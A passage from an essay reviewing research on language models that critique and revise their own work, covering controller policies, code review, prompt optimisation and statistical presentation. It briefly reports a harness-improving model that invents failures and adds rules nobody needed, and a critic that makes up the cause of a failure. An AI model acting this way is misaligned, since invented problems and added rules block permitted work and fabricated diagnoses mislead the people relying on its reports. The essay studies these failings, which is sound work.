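GPT-4.1 corrected about 22% of its wrong answers, so the review could raise accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than 11% of the right ones. If the model had started at 95% accuracy and corrected the same share of its errors, that limit would have been 1.2%. The same reviewing behaviour can therefore improve poor work and damage good work. A stronger model might also leave more of its right answers alone, but it would have to leave nearly all of them alone to gain from a review.

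### Missed errors and failed repairs

Newer reasoning models do slightly better at unaided revision. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions in 11 fields, including law and mathematics. Each question came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise each answer up to four times, or stop when they judged it good enough. Across the models, the change in pass rate ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Most of the models that gained more than a point were proprietary reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%.

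Gemini's score rose much further, to 75.8%, when Lee and colleagues gave it the checklist and left it to work out how to meet the criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4% when feedback after each attempt identified the criteria it had missed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. That is probably true, but a checklist also reveals what the grader is looking for, which may not be obvious from the question.

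Most answers on this benchmark started out incomplete, so it mainly measures missed errors rather than damage to good work. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got worse when it revised. Lee and colleagues' breakdown, which appears to count individual criteria, shows that in its first revision it lost about 6% of the criteria it had already met and gained about 3% of those it had not. In its second revision, it lost 43% and gained 14%. It also wrote much less reasoning after the first attempt, with far fewer signs of checking its work.

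Repair can fail even when a model has been told what is wrong. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions, each with an obvious wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Only 59 of the first 256 questions met the rules, which included a ban on copying known examples. The models were told which questions had failed, and in most conditions they wrote themselves advice before trying again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85.4% of the failed retries had the same type of fault as the original. Only failed questions went back for revision, so the study did not test whether the models would spoil good ones.

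Jin and Chen's results suggest a similar weakness in code review. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program under the full prompt, it identified the right type of bug in its explanation only 59% of the time on HumanEval and 71% on MBPP. It almost always described the symptom correctly, but a description like "gives the wrong output" is likely to be true of any faulty program.

A missed error leaves work unchanged, but false alarms and botched repairs of minor faults harm good work. The programs in the code study were correct, so every rejection was a false alarm. In CartPole and Pong, the critic often responded to a real but rare failure, as in the three logged episodes, and the repair caused the damage.

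### Revising several answers and voting

Revising several answers separately and taking a vote can limit the damage from bad revisions. Bilal and colleagues had four small open models solve each mathematics problem eight times. In each attempt, the model went through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting its solution, and the most common final answer was selected. Individual corrections did more harm than good in some rounds, but a mistake that affects one or two attempts rarely changes the result of a vote.

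In one geometry problem, one of eight attempts had the right answer after the second and third rounds but then replaced it with a wrong one, and the model's own critique did not catch the error. Five of the other seven attempts ended with the right answer, so the vote was still correct.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this procedure and 29.4% with a plain vote among eight unrevised attempts. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only from 79.0% to 81.6%. Each revised attempt required 13 calls to the model instead of one, and Bilal and colleagues did not compare the method with a plain vote that used the same amount of computing. The critique contributed little, since the smaller model still scored 55.6% without it.

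### Keeping the better version

When a program can score each version, keep-best selection can discard bad revisions by keeping a revision only if it scores at least as well as the original. The one-rollout variant of the controller system used keep-best selection and was otherwise identical to the variant that always adopted the revision. The table compares their average scores on five of the ten tasks.

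| Task | Always adopt the revision | Keep the better version |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 378 | 416 |
| Pong | 1.86 | 2.20 |
| Swimmer | 111 | 170 |
| Pole balancer with variable force | 141 | 380 |
| FrozenLake | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Keep-best selection had the higher average on all ten tasks. Part of this gain is automatic, because the program records the higher of two scores in every cycle. Judged by the best policy each variant found, keep-best selection won on four tasks, lost on four and tied on two. It helped mainly by rejecting bad edits, and it did not reliably lead to better policies.

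It also did little to improve the critic's edits. About 29% of revisions were still harmful on each task, but the program discarded them. Selection can't make up for poor proposals. When the program chose the better of two policies that the language model had proposed without seeing any rollouts, the chosen policy averaged only 338 on CartPole and 0.86 on Pong.

The CartPole edit that cut a policy's result from 436 steps to 173 shows why testing is necessary. The critic knew that 15 of the 20 runs had been perfect, described the failures as sporadic and made only two small changes. A limit on edit size would probably have allowed the edit, and the explanation for it reads like careful reasoning, but the program rejected it because of its score.

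An edit that could gain 64 steps or lose 263 needs an 80% chance of success to break even if the program has to adopt it. With keep-best selection, a failed edit uses up only the 20 rollouts that tested it.

That test required no extra runs in this experiment, because the program already had to run each revised policy to record its score. In other settings, selection can double the amount of evaluation needed. Some tests are also risky, such as trying a new controller on a real robot. Many kinds of work, such as essays and business plans, have no reliable score to compare.

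### When the better score is luck

Keep-best selection can also choose the wrong version, because scores from a small number of runs are noisy. Suppose the original policy fails in 5% of runs and the revision fails in 10%. If the program runs each one 20 times and keeps the revision whenever it scores at least as well as the original, it will keep the revision 39% of the time. Requiring a strictly better score reduces this to 17%. Running each one 200 times, with ties still going to the revision, reduces it to about 3%.

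One of the accepted edits in the logs may have raised the score only by chance. The original policy had 19 perfect CartPole runs and one that ended at step 303, for an average of 490. After the critic raised one weight from 5.5 to 6.0, the average was 494, and the program kept the revision. Over 20 runs, the original policy fell 197 steps short of a perfect total and the revised one fell 126 short, so a single failed run that happened to last longer could account for the whole improvement.

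Selection also inflates the recorded scores. If two policies both fail in 5% of runs and the program keeps whichever does better over 20 runs, the winner's recorded failure rate will average 2.4%. With ten such policies, there is a 99% chance that at least one will have no failures. In the controller system, these scores go into the history that guides later proposals. Developers face the same problem when they choose among rewritten prompts by their scores on a validation set. The usual remedy is to test the winner again on fresh runs and trust only the new score.

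Abu Hara and colleagues estimate that chance played a small role, but their estimate covers only harmful revisions in the variant that adopted every revision. It does not show how often a worse policy passed selection by luck.

### Running the proposed fix against the original

Jin and Chen use a similar check to catch false rejections of code. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, their filter runs both versions on the exercise's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The results determine what happens to the verdict:

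| Original program | Proposed fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same way | The filter accepts the original |
| Passes | Fails | The filter accepts the original |
| Fails | Passes | The rejection stands |
| Fails | Fails | The filter goes back to the exercise's own tests, and the model gets up to two more chances to judge |

If the last case remains unresolved, the rejection stands.

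The filter uses the fix to test the model's claim that the original program has a fault. Repairing a real fault should change the program's behavior on some input, so if the two versions behave the same way, the filter keeps the original. Keep-best selection instead adopts the revision in a tie. This is risky when a policy already has a perfect score, because an edit can then only introduce faults that the test runs missed.

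The filter reduced the average false rejection rate under the full prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Claude's rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, and GPT-4o's on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%. The starting rates differ somewhat from those in the earlier table (Claude's by ten points), which suggests that the verdicts vary between runs. The share of faulty programs that the models accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. It can rise because a faulty program can pass the filter if the tests don't cover its fault.

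These results probably overstate how useful the filter would be in practice. It relies partly on the exercises' own tests, and a developer who already has good tests could run them without asking a model. The remaining false rejections probably come largely from the extra tests GPT-4o generated, because it can invent a requirement in a test as easily as in a review. A harder trial would use only those extra tests, since developers most need a model's judgement when they have no tests of their own.

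## Learning from failures alone when rewriting prompts

Prompt optimisation is the automatic rewriting of a language model's instructions. One model answers a batch of questions under the current prompt. A critic model then reads some of the questions, along with their answers and marks, and writes a new prompt, which the program usually tests before adopting. The first model's weights stay the same, so developers can use the method on models they cannot retrain.

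The critic typically sees a few examples at a time, and some optimisers show it only wrong answers. These optimisers sometimes do worse than those that also show successes, but in the most direct comparison so far, showing only failures gave the largest average gain. This suggests that bad examples don't always distort a critic's judgement.

### An early warning about failures

In *StraGo*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) described prompt drift, in which a new prompt fixes some failures but breaks cases that the old prompt handled correctly. They argued that learning from failures alone can cause drift, especially when the failures are outliers. To measure it, they defined the *adverse correction rate* as the share of initially right answers that become wrong under the new prompt, and the *beneficial correction rate* as the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

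The prompt optimiser StraGo has its critic study equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In tests with GPT-4, its developers compared it with APO, an older optimiser that learns only from wrong answers. The starting prompt already got 77.83% right on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| MedQA | APO | StraGo |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 90 (34.62%) | 70 (26.92%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 95 (10.41%) | 41 (4.49%) |
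| Final accuracy | 77.41% | 80.05% |

APO repaired more errors than StraGo but still ended with slightly lower accuracy than it started with. There were 3.5 right answers for every wrong one, so a prompt that repaired 34.62% of the errors would lower accuracy if it also made more than 9.9% of the right answers wrong.

StraGo also drafts step-by-step strategies and merges pairs of prompts, so removing the successes from StraGo is a better test than comparing the two optimisers. On MedMCQA, another medical set, removing them raised the adverse correction rate from 4.35% to 8.10%. The beneficial rate also rose, from 12.3% to 16.02%, but accuracy fell from 67.20% to 66.00%. On TREC, a question-sorting task with a weaker starting prompt (71.10%), the adverse rate rose only from 3.86% to 4.67%, and accuracy fell by three points, mostly because the new prompt repaired fewer errors. APO had the lowest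 adverse rate of all the optimisers on TREC, at 3.56%.

Learning from failures alone hurt performance most clearly on the medical questions and did little harm on TREC. None of these comparisons varied how unusual the failures were, so the point about outliers remains a conjecture.

### Nine ways to choose the evidence

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, used one search procedure throughout and varied mainly what the critic saw. ("Reflector" is a common name for the critic in this field.) Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, both answered the questions and wrote the prompts, with its reasoning mode off. Each search ran for 20 rounds, and a round had four steps:

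1. The program picks one of the better prompts found so far, and the model uses it to answer 20 training questions.
2. The program forms five groups of three from the results, and the critic writes a new prompt from each group.
3. The model answers each group's three questions again under the new prompt, which goes no further unless it scores strictly higher than the old one did.
4. The best of the remaining prompts faces a separate calibration set of 98 to 150 questions.

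The prompt with the highest calibration score at the end of the search then faced a held-out test three times.

The failures-only strategy filled every group with wrong answers. The natural mix drew groups at random, and the balanced mix used either two failures and one success or the reverse. One variant of the natural mix asked the critic to write down subject knowledge, and another forbade this. In a third, a language model chose among the new prompts before the three-question test. Two strategies showed the critic no examples, one with the three-question test and one without. The last strategy alternated between showing examples and showing none.

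The five datasets cover competition and symbolic mathematics (LiveBench-Math), olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench), graduate-level science (GPQA), questions that combine facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA), and requests with rules that a program can check (IFBench). The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Strategy | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Mean |
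|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting accuracy* | *34.0%* | *62.7%* | *65.3%* | *37.6%* | *30.0%* | *45.9%* |
| Failures only | +33.7 | +7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.3 | +8.0 |
| Balanced mix | +28.2 | +6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | +6.2 | +7.5 |
| Alternating | +12.6 | +3.6 | −2.7 | +7.8 | +4.5 | +5.2 |
| Natural mix, knowledge requested | +12.9 | +4.7 | −0.9 | +6.0 | +0.5 | +4.6 |
| No examples, with three-question test | +12.2 | +5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
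| Natural mix, knowledge forbidden | +10.5 | +6.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| Natural mix | +13.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
| Natural mix, model as judge | +8.5 | +0.2 | +1.1 | −1.3 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| No examples, without three-question test | +6.8 | +5.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

Learning from failures alone scored highest, but its half-point lead over the balanced mix means little. The judge strategy kept the starting prompt on both GPQA and HotpotQA, so its score changes of +1.1 and −1.3 there are due to chance.

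The lead also depends on one dataset, LiveBench-Math, where failures-only raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. Across the other four datasets, its average gain was only 1.5 points. That ranked sixth of the nine strategies, behind the balanced mix (2.3) and alternating (3.3).

The adverse correction rates are no kinder to the idea that successes protect what already works.

| Dataset | Right at the start | Failures only | Natural mix | Balanced mix |
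|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 40 of 98 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 93 of 150 | 2.2% | Prompt unchanged | 5.4% |
| GPQA | 97 of 150 | 19.6% | 10.3% | 16.5% |
| HotpotQA | 55 of 150 | Prompt unchanged | 7.3% | Prompt unchanged |
| IFBench | 26 of 100 | 19.2% | 19.2% | 11.5% |

The prompt written from failures turned fewer right answers wrong than the one written from a balanced mix on both mathematics sets, but more on GPQA and IFBench. The counts are small: the 7.5% and 25.0% on LiveBench-Math are three and ten answers out of 40. Some of those answers might have changed even without a new prompt, because these rates come from a single evaluation and the model's answers vary. The starting prompt got 40 questions right in that evaluation but must have averaged about 30 in the other two.

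Failures-only lost 3.1 points on GPQA, which had the highest starting accuracy. The drop resembles the MedQA result, but the failures can't be the main cause here, because every strategy that changed the GPQA prompt ended with a lower score. The critic that saw no examples and skipped the three-question test lost 3.6 points.

### An error of format behind the largest gain

Zhou and Cheng suggest that learning from failures may have improved the model's reasoning procedures on mathematics while leaving its successful methods unchanged. The prompts they printed point to a more mundane explanation for the LiveBench-Math result. Some of its multiple-choice questions ask for the letter of the answer five times, but the marking program seems to have accepted only a single letter, so a model that correctly chose E and wrote "EEEEE" got no credit.

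The failures-only prompt instructs the model to ignore requests to repeat the letter and to put a single letter in the answer box. The balanced-mix prompt gives much the same advice after a muddled discussion of what the marking program might accept. The natural-mix prompt instructs the model to repeat the letter as requested, and its gain was less than half as large. Nobody has measured how much of the 33.7-point gain came from the single-letter instruction, but it was probably a good part. If so, the model got better at giving answers in the form the marking program accepts without getting much better at mathematics.

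A critic that is shown only failures is well suited to fixing an error like this, because the error recurs and has one cause, which the feedback makes plain. One added sentence can fix it with little risk to answers that were already right. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a smaller gain of the same kind in tests of a DeepSeek model on the MATH-500 problem set. GEPA, a widely used optimiser that learns from records of a model's work, raised exact matches from 85.2% to 90.8%. Its prompt specified conventions such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches.

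### Why the controllers fared differently

A critic that was shown only bad answers did well here, even though the critic in the control experiments damaged policies by reacting to one bad run. Both results can be true because the two critics were used in different situations.

In the prompt experiments, the model initially got about two-thirds of the LiveBench-Math questions wrong, and about a third even on GPQA, so three random failures were typical of a large part of its work. Abu Hara and colleagues similarly found that revisions on Pong helped on average when the worst run was typical of the policy. A high failure rate also means that a rewritten prompt can break many right answers and still raise the score. The failures-only prompt on LiveBench-Math repaired 37 of the 58 wrong answers, so it could have broken up to 36 of the 40 right ones and still improved the total. The better the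 starting prompt, the fewer right answers a rewrite can break without lowering the score, and the same applies to models that revise their own answers.

The starting prompts also contained little that a rewrite could break. Each was a one-line request such as "Answer the given question" plus a fixed note about the answer format, except the HotpotQA prompt, which had only the note. A nearly perfect controller, by contrast, depends on a balance among all its numbers, and changing any one of them can upset that balance.

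Testing also made a difference. The control study counted every revision, while Zhou and Cheng mostly report on the prompt that survived each search. Failures-only took an average of 3.2 rounds to produce a prompt that beat its parent on the calibration set. That was the best figure of the nine, but about two rounds in three still produced no improvement. The final scores don't show how bad the discarded prompts were.

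The three-question test did not protect the failures-only method from drift. Where answers were marked right or wrong, the old prompt scored zero on a group of three failures, so a new prompt passed by getting one right. The group included no questions the old prompt had solved, so the test could not detect whether the new prompt got those wrong. Only the calibration set could catch such losses, and it missed some of them. On GPQA, the failures-only prompt scored 4.7 points higher than the starting prompt on the calibration set but 3.1 points lower on the test set.

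The same test put the natural mix at a disadvantage. If the old prompt got all three questions in a group right, no new prompt could beat it, so the critic's work on that group was wasted. At OlympiadBench's starting accuracy, this would happen to about a quarter of the groups. Part of the gap between failures-only and the natural mix may therefore come from how the program tested the prompts rather than from what the critic read.

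The experiment has other limits. One small model did both jobs, and a critic from another family might make better use of successes. Each combination of strategy and dataset had only one search, so the three final evaluations show how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the prompt would differ if the search were repeated. Each strategy got the same number of rounds, but not the same amount of computing. Because the program drew failures at random instead of picking the worst, the results provide little evidence about how a critic responds to an especially striking one.

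### Grouping failures by cause

Three failures picked at random may share a cause or have nothing in common, and the critic has to guess which. Some optimisers look for recurring causes before rewriting the prompt.

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) run the current prompt on the entire training set. A language model writes up to three short diagnoses of each failure, and the program clusters similar diagnoses into topics. The critic gets the reports from earlier rounds and a new report with the overall scores, the main recurring topics and a few examples of each. The table compares this method with GEPA and with ACE, which builds up a playbook of strategies from individual examples. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and GPT-4.1 answered the questions.

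| Method | HotpotQA | LiveBench-Math | Formula (financial calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 46.6 → 64.4 | 40.6 → 46.2 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| ACE | 55.4 → 66.6 | 54.1 → 61.6 | 71.1 → 85.5 |
| Reflective Prompt Tuning | 55.5 → 68.4 | 58.1 → 70.5 | 72.3 → 84.0 |

Grouping seems to have helped most on mathematics, but the methods started from different prompts, so their final scores are hard to compare. It also depended on a capable critic. When three other models replaced GPT-5, the method gained less than two points on Formula, while ACE still gained about 12 to 14. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that lessons from individual examples may suit specialised calculations better. They compared whole systems, so the results don't show how much grouping contributed compared with the overall scores or the earlier reports.

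A related method, *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), sorts failures into named categories and gives the critic the number and percentage of failures in each. These figures supply some of the frequency information that a handful of examples leaves out.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) provides the best evidence that grouping failures itself helps. It presents Forge, an optimiser built around a memory of failure types. In one run, an agent had to follow every classical artist with enough followers on a music service, but it read only the first page of results and missed one. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge filed both failures under incomplete search of paged results, a description of the mistake that doesn't mention the apps.

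When progress stalls, Forge uses these types to write new training questions, including some where the obvious fix would be wrong. For example, a model lost a mark for answering "Michael J. Fox" when the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox". A critic could easily conclude that full names are always better, so Forge also wrote a question asking for the professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson. The right answer is Whoopi Goldberg, and a model prompted to always give full names will get it wrong.

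Yuan and Qian added the parts of the system one at a time and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 55.66 |
| Prompt optimisation alone | 64.17 |
| With new questions based on random training examples | 62.38 |
| With new questions based on grouped failures | 68.24 |
| With contrasting and harder variants as well | 72.18 |

Extra questions raised the score when Forge based them on failure types, but questions based on random examples lowered it. The full system gained 16.52 points over the starting prompt, compared with 9.67 for GEPA and 11.60 for ACE. In Forge, grouping failures by type mainly determines what the critic receives in later rounds, so the result doesn't show that a grouped summary of the same failures would help as much.

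### Contrasting failures with successes

The successes in a balanced mix come from other questions, so they show what the model can do but not what went wrong in the failures. A success on the same task as a failure is more informative, because the critic can look for where the two attempts diverge.

Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026), in *ContraPrompt*, let a model try each question up to three times, with some feedback after a failure. On a retry, the model corrected between 20% and 37% of its first failures. The critic compares the reasoning in the worst and best attempts and extracts a general rule. ContraPrompt groups unsolved questions by type of error. It beat GEPA by 8.29 points on HotpotQA, 7.14 on GPQA Diamond, 2.21 on a test about data-protection law and 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

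Removing the contrast lowered average performance by 16% in relative terms. So did showing only the two final answers, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning. The pairs aren't a clean comparison, though, because the later attempt had feedback that the first one lacked. The critic may therefore credit a change of approach for a result that the feedback caused.

Some failures reveal nothing about the prompt, such as those caused by a broken purchase button on a website or by inconsistent marking. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA-Curator*, tested how such failures affect GEPA, using tasks on a copy of the GitLab website. They mixed tasks that a better prompt could fix with one of three other kinds: easy tasks, impossible tasks, or tasks that succeeded or failed unpredictably. GEPA came to solve nearly all the tasks when the added ones were easy, but peaked at 12 of 16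 when they were impossible or unpredictable. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem with the controllers, because the critic drew lessons from failures that its edits could not usefully address, and performance suffered on tasks it could have fixed.

Their remedy is a second model, the curator, that reads the history of each task. It skips tasks that look unfixable or already solved, and gives the critic an earlier success on the same task when it can find a reliable one. With Claude Opus 5 as critic and curator, success on four websites rose from 73.1% to 84.5%, compared with 79.5% for GEPA. On the standard test set of AppWorld, which tests agents that use everyday apps, GEPA scored 38.0%. Skipping tasks alone raised this to 46.9%, adding earlier successes alone raised it to 46.8%, and doing both raised it to 58.7%.

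Yu and colleagues argue that testing new prompts can't replace this kind of selection, because noisy scores let some bad prompts through and rejecting a prompt doesn't improve the next one.

Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, ran four small models on programming tasks with reasoning on and off, and kept the cases where reasoning turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. A larger model used the first kind of case to write advice on what to do and the second to write guard instructions on what to avoid. With reasoning off, the resulting prompts improved performance in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, by an average of 3.5 points. GEPA did equally well on average, but its prompts added about 700 tokens to each request, compared with 56 for the advisory prompts.

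The guard instructions, which resemble what a critic would need to protect work that is already good, helped on two tasks and hurt on a third. Removing them lowered accuracy by 1.41 points on predicting a program's errors and by 1.54 points on writing code, but raised it by 3.59 points on working out a program's input from its output. Removing the positive advice lowered accuracy on all three tasks, by 2.78 to 4.53 points.

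## Ways of presenting evidence that reduce the bias

Abu Hara and colleagues reduced the damage to good controllers by removing the worst rollout from the critic's prompt and adding figures on how often the policy failed. The share of harmful revisions fell by more than half. But they changed several things at once, and their follow-up tests only partly show which changes mattered. Experiments on other tasks provide some of the missing evidence, because they test the effects of counts, written tallies and separate judgements individually.

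### A typical run, summary figures and a reason to do nothing

In the full system, the critic sees one of the 20 rollouts, the one whose score is closest to the median. It also gets the mean, minimum and maximum of both score and rollout length, and the number of successes and failures. Under the revision rule, once a policy's average score reaches a set threshold, the critic should leave the policy unchanged or make only one very small, strongly justified edit. The thresholds are close to the maximum scores, at 480 out of 500 on CartPole and 2.8 out of 3 on Pong.

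If every run either succeeds or fails, the median rollout is a failure only when at least about half the runs fail, so the critic sees a failure in detail only when the policy fails often. In one logged episode of FrozenLake, a game played on a slippery grid, a policy reached the goal in 9 of 20 runs, and the median rollout was a failure. The critic saw the player going back and forth between two squares and changed the move for one of them, and the successes rose to 14.

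The prompt also gives the critic steps to follow before it writes any numbers. The critic should use the statistics to "separate systematic failures from occasional ones", examine the median rollout, preserve behaviour that fits the stronger statistics, and revise only the numbers most responsible for the problem. It should avoid changing any number by more than 1.0 without strong evidence and, if the success rate is already high, avoid over-fitting to the displayed rollout. The reply has to begin with the new numbers, so the critic has to sort failures in its reasoning trace, which the logs leave out.

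The CartPole edit that raised an average from 490.15 to 493.70, perhaps by luck, shows how the remedy works on a good policy. Only one of the 20 runs had failed, at step 303, and the median rollout was perfect. The average was above 480, so the revision rule applied. The critic wrote that the policy was "already highly effective", with one occasional failure, and changed a single weight. In the three-rollout variant, the critic had made at least five changes to a similarly good policy and ruined it.

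The critic's diagnosis was much worse than its edit. It blamed the failure on a weak push to the right when the pole leaned slightly and the cart was moving. But it had seen only the failed run's score and length, so it must have guessed or made up the cause. It also described the weight it changed as the one for the cart's velocity in the "push left" total, but judging by the order of the numbers in the policy, it was the one for the cart's position in the "push right" total. The edit made that weight equal to the matching weight in the "push left" total, so the cart's position no longer affected the choice. The critic also had a better reason for the edit, because an earlier policy with a similar configuration had scored 500 in every run.

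### Fewer and smaller mistakes

The critic made fewer harmful revisions with the full remedy than with the three-rollout variant. Its edits were also smaller and produced larger gains on average.

| | CartPole, three rollouts | CartPole, full remedy | Pong, three rollouts | Pong, full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful revisions | 30.4% | 13.7% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Average change in score per revision | +5.6 | +45.3 | +0.16 | +0.87 |
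| Average size of edit | 4.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Broke a nearly perfect policy | 18.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Small fix that backfired | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, because the full remedy lets the critic leave a good policy unchanged, while the three-rollout variant required a change every time. A perfect policy left unchanged will usually score the same again, which counts as an accepted revision with an edit size of zero. Abu Hara and colleagues don't report how many revisions changed nothing, so it is unclear how much better the critic's actual edits were.

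The full remedy also had the higher average score on eight of the ten tasks. The gap was largest on some of the tasks with continuous movements, such as the swimming robot (260 against 110) and the pole balancer with variable force (756 against 194). The three-rollout variant scored slightly higher on FrozenLake (0.63 against 0.62) and on Nim, a game of taking sticks from a pile (0.63 against 0.61), but both gaps are well within the variation between experiments. On FrozenLake, even the policies the program kept failed in more than a third of runs, so a failed run was fairly typical and showing one to the critic should do less harm.

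### Which part did the work

Abu Hara and colleagues also ran the remedy on CartPole and Pong with the revision rule turned off. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across ten experiments in brackets.

| | CartPole | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Three rollouts | 432 (60) | 1.83 (0.79) |
| Median rollout and statistics, no rule | 438 (64) | 2.40 (0.59) |
| Median rollout, statistics and rule | 475 (17) | 2.51 (0.21) |

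They conclude that the median rollout and statistics bring most of the gains, and that the rule mainly adds stability. This fits Pong, where about 84% of the improvement over the three-rollout variant appeared without the rule, but not CartPole, where only about 15% did.

Their conclusion relies instead on a comparison with older methods that use only scores. Those methods averaged about 255 on CartPole, and the remedy scored far higher even without the rule. But the older methods have no critic that reads rollouts. The three-rollout variant has one, along with keep-best selection, and it already scored 432, so the median rollout and statistics can't account for most of the remedy's lead over the older methods.

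The types of harmful edit support the same conclusion. On CartPole, the share of revisions that were harmful fell by 16.7 percentage points, and the share that broke a nearly perfect policy fell by 16.5 points. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from fewer mistakes of the kind the rule is meant to prevent. On Pong, the drops were 19.9 and 5.4 points, so most of the improvement came from fewer harmful edits of other kinds. This may be because the three-rollout variant produced fewer nearly perfect policies on Pong for the critic to break.

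With ten experiments per condition, these differences between averages are all uncertain. The rule's 36-point gain on CartPole is about 1.7 standard errors, and the 0.57-point gain on Pong from the median rollout and statistics is about 1.8. The rule's effect on consistency is clearer. With the rule, the standard deviation was about a quarter as large on CartPole and about a third as large on Pong.

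It is also unclear whether their setting turned the rule off. They describe setting the threshold to minus infinity, but the prompt applies the rule to any policy that scores at or above the threshold, so taken literally this setting would protect every policy. A critic that followed such a rule would change very little, and the score should have dropped towards 338, the system's average on CartPole when it chose between two proposals without a critic. The score was 438, which suggests that the rule was off or that the critic ignored it. They also tested a threshold of 240 on CartPole, which they describe as weakening the rule, and the average was 446. As the prompt is worded, a lower threshold extends the rule to mediocre policies, so that result may show the harm of leaving too many policies alone.

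The rule has gaps even at its normal setting. In the three harmful episodes described earlier, it would have applied to the policies that averaged 2.95 on Pong and 497 on CartPole, but not to the Pong policy that averaged 2.75. It also doesn't protect a CartPole policy with 19 perfect runs and one that ends before step 100, because that policy averages just under 480. It didn't protect the policy that fell from 436 steps to 173 either. A threshold that allowed one or two failures in 20 runs would cover the Pong policy that averaged 2.75 and the CartPole policy with one short run.

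Research on agents gives some support for letting a model propose no change. A *harness* is the software that supplies a language model's tools, instructions and checks, and some developers use a second model to improve it. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) tested what this second model does when there is nothing to fix. When it made a single proposal, it invented a failure only if its instructions presupposed that failures existed, and then only under certain conditions. When it worked in a loop and could only add rules, it invented failures even under neutral instructions. Always prompting for a revision also presupposes that something failed.

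The control study had no variant that gave the critic the statistics without the median rollout, and none that gave it the worst rollout along with the statistics. The results therefore don't show whether removing the worst rollout was necessary, or whether also giving the critic the number of failures would have offset its effect.

### Counts, percentages and words

People reason better about some statistics when they see counts rather than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed this in 1995 with *natural frequencies*, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as frequency counts that preserve base rates. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* gives their best-known example. Of 10,000 women who go for breast screening, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive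 test has cancer is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. A reader given percentages (1% have cancer, 80% of them test positive, and so do about 10% of the rest) has to apply Bayes' rule to get the same answer.

A meta-analysis of 35 studies found that about 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given percentages, so most people still failed with the easier format. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* also found a benefit for experts. In one experiment, 24 physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive test. The right answer was about 5%, and their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 physicians who got the information as natural frequencies, 16 found the right answer.

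"One failure in 20 runs" is already a natural frequency, so it needs no conversion. Natural frequencies could be more useful for checking a suspected cause. Suppose the one failed CartPole run began with the pole leaning to the right. A critic given only that run may attribute the failure to the lean. If 9 of the 20 runs began with a lean to the right and 8 of those were perfect, the lean can't be the whole explanation. A program could compute these counts from the full set of records, which the critic isn't given.

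There is little direct evidence that natural frequencies help language models. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) asked Gemini and ChatGPT to solve one puzzle about unreliable witnesses using Gigerenzer's natural frequency method. Gemini converted one percentage into a count, kept the others as percentages, and reached the right conclusion through a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the problem with Bayes' theorem and then again with 1,000 imaginary cases. A model that can already apply Bayes' theorem has less to gain from counts than most people do.

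It is safer to give the probability of a failure as a number than to call it "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models tend to interpret verbal expressions of probability as higher than people do, and the gap may be larger for negatively worded ones such as "unlikely". Asking for explanations made each model's answers more consistent but did not correct the bias. A model may therefore think a failure described as "unlikely" is more common than the report's author meant.

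A number can also mislead if "failure" is poorly defined. In one Pong log, the statistics given to the critic counted a run as a success if it earned 1 point, even though a perfect run earns 3. If the program always used that cut-off, a policy that returned exactly one ball in every run would have had a 100% success rate.

### Counting before judging

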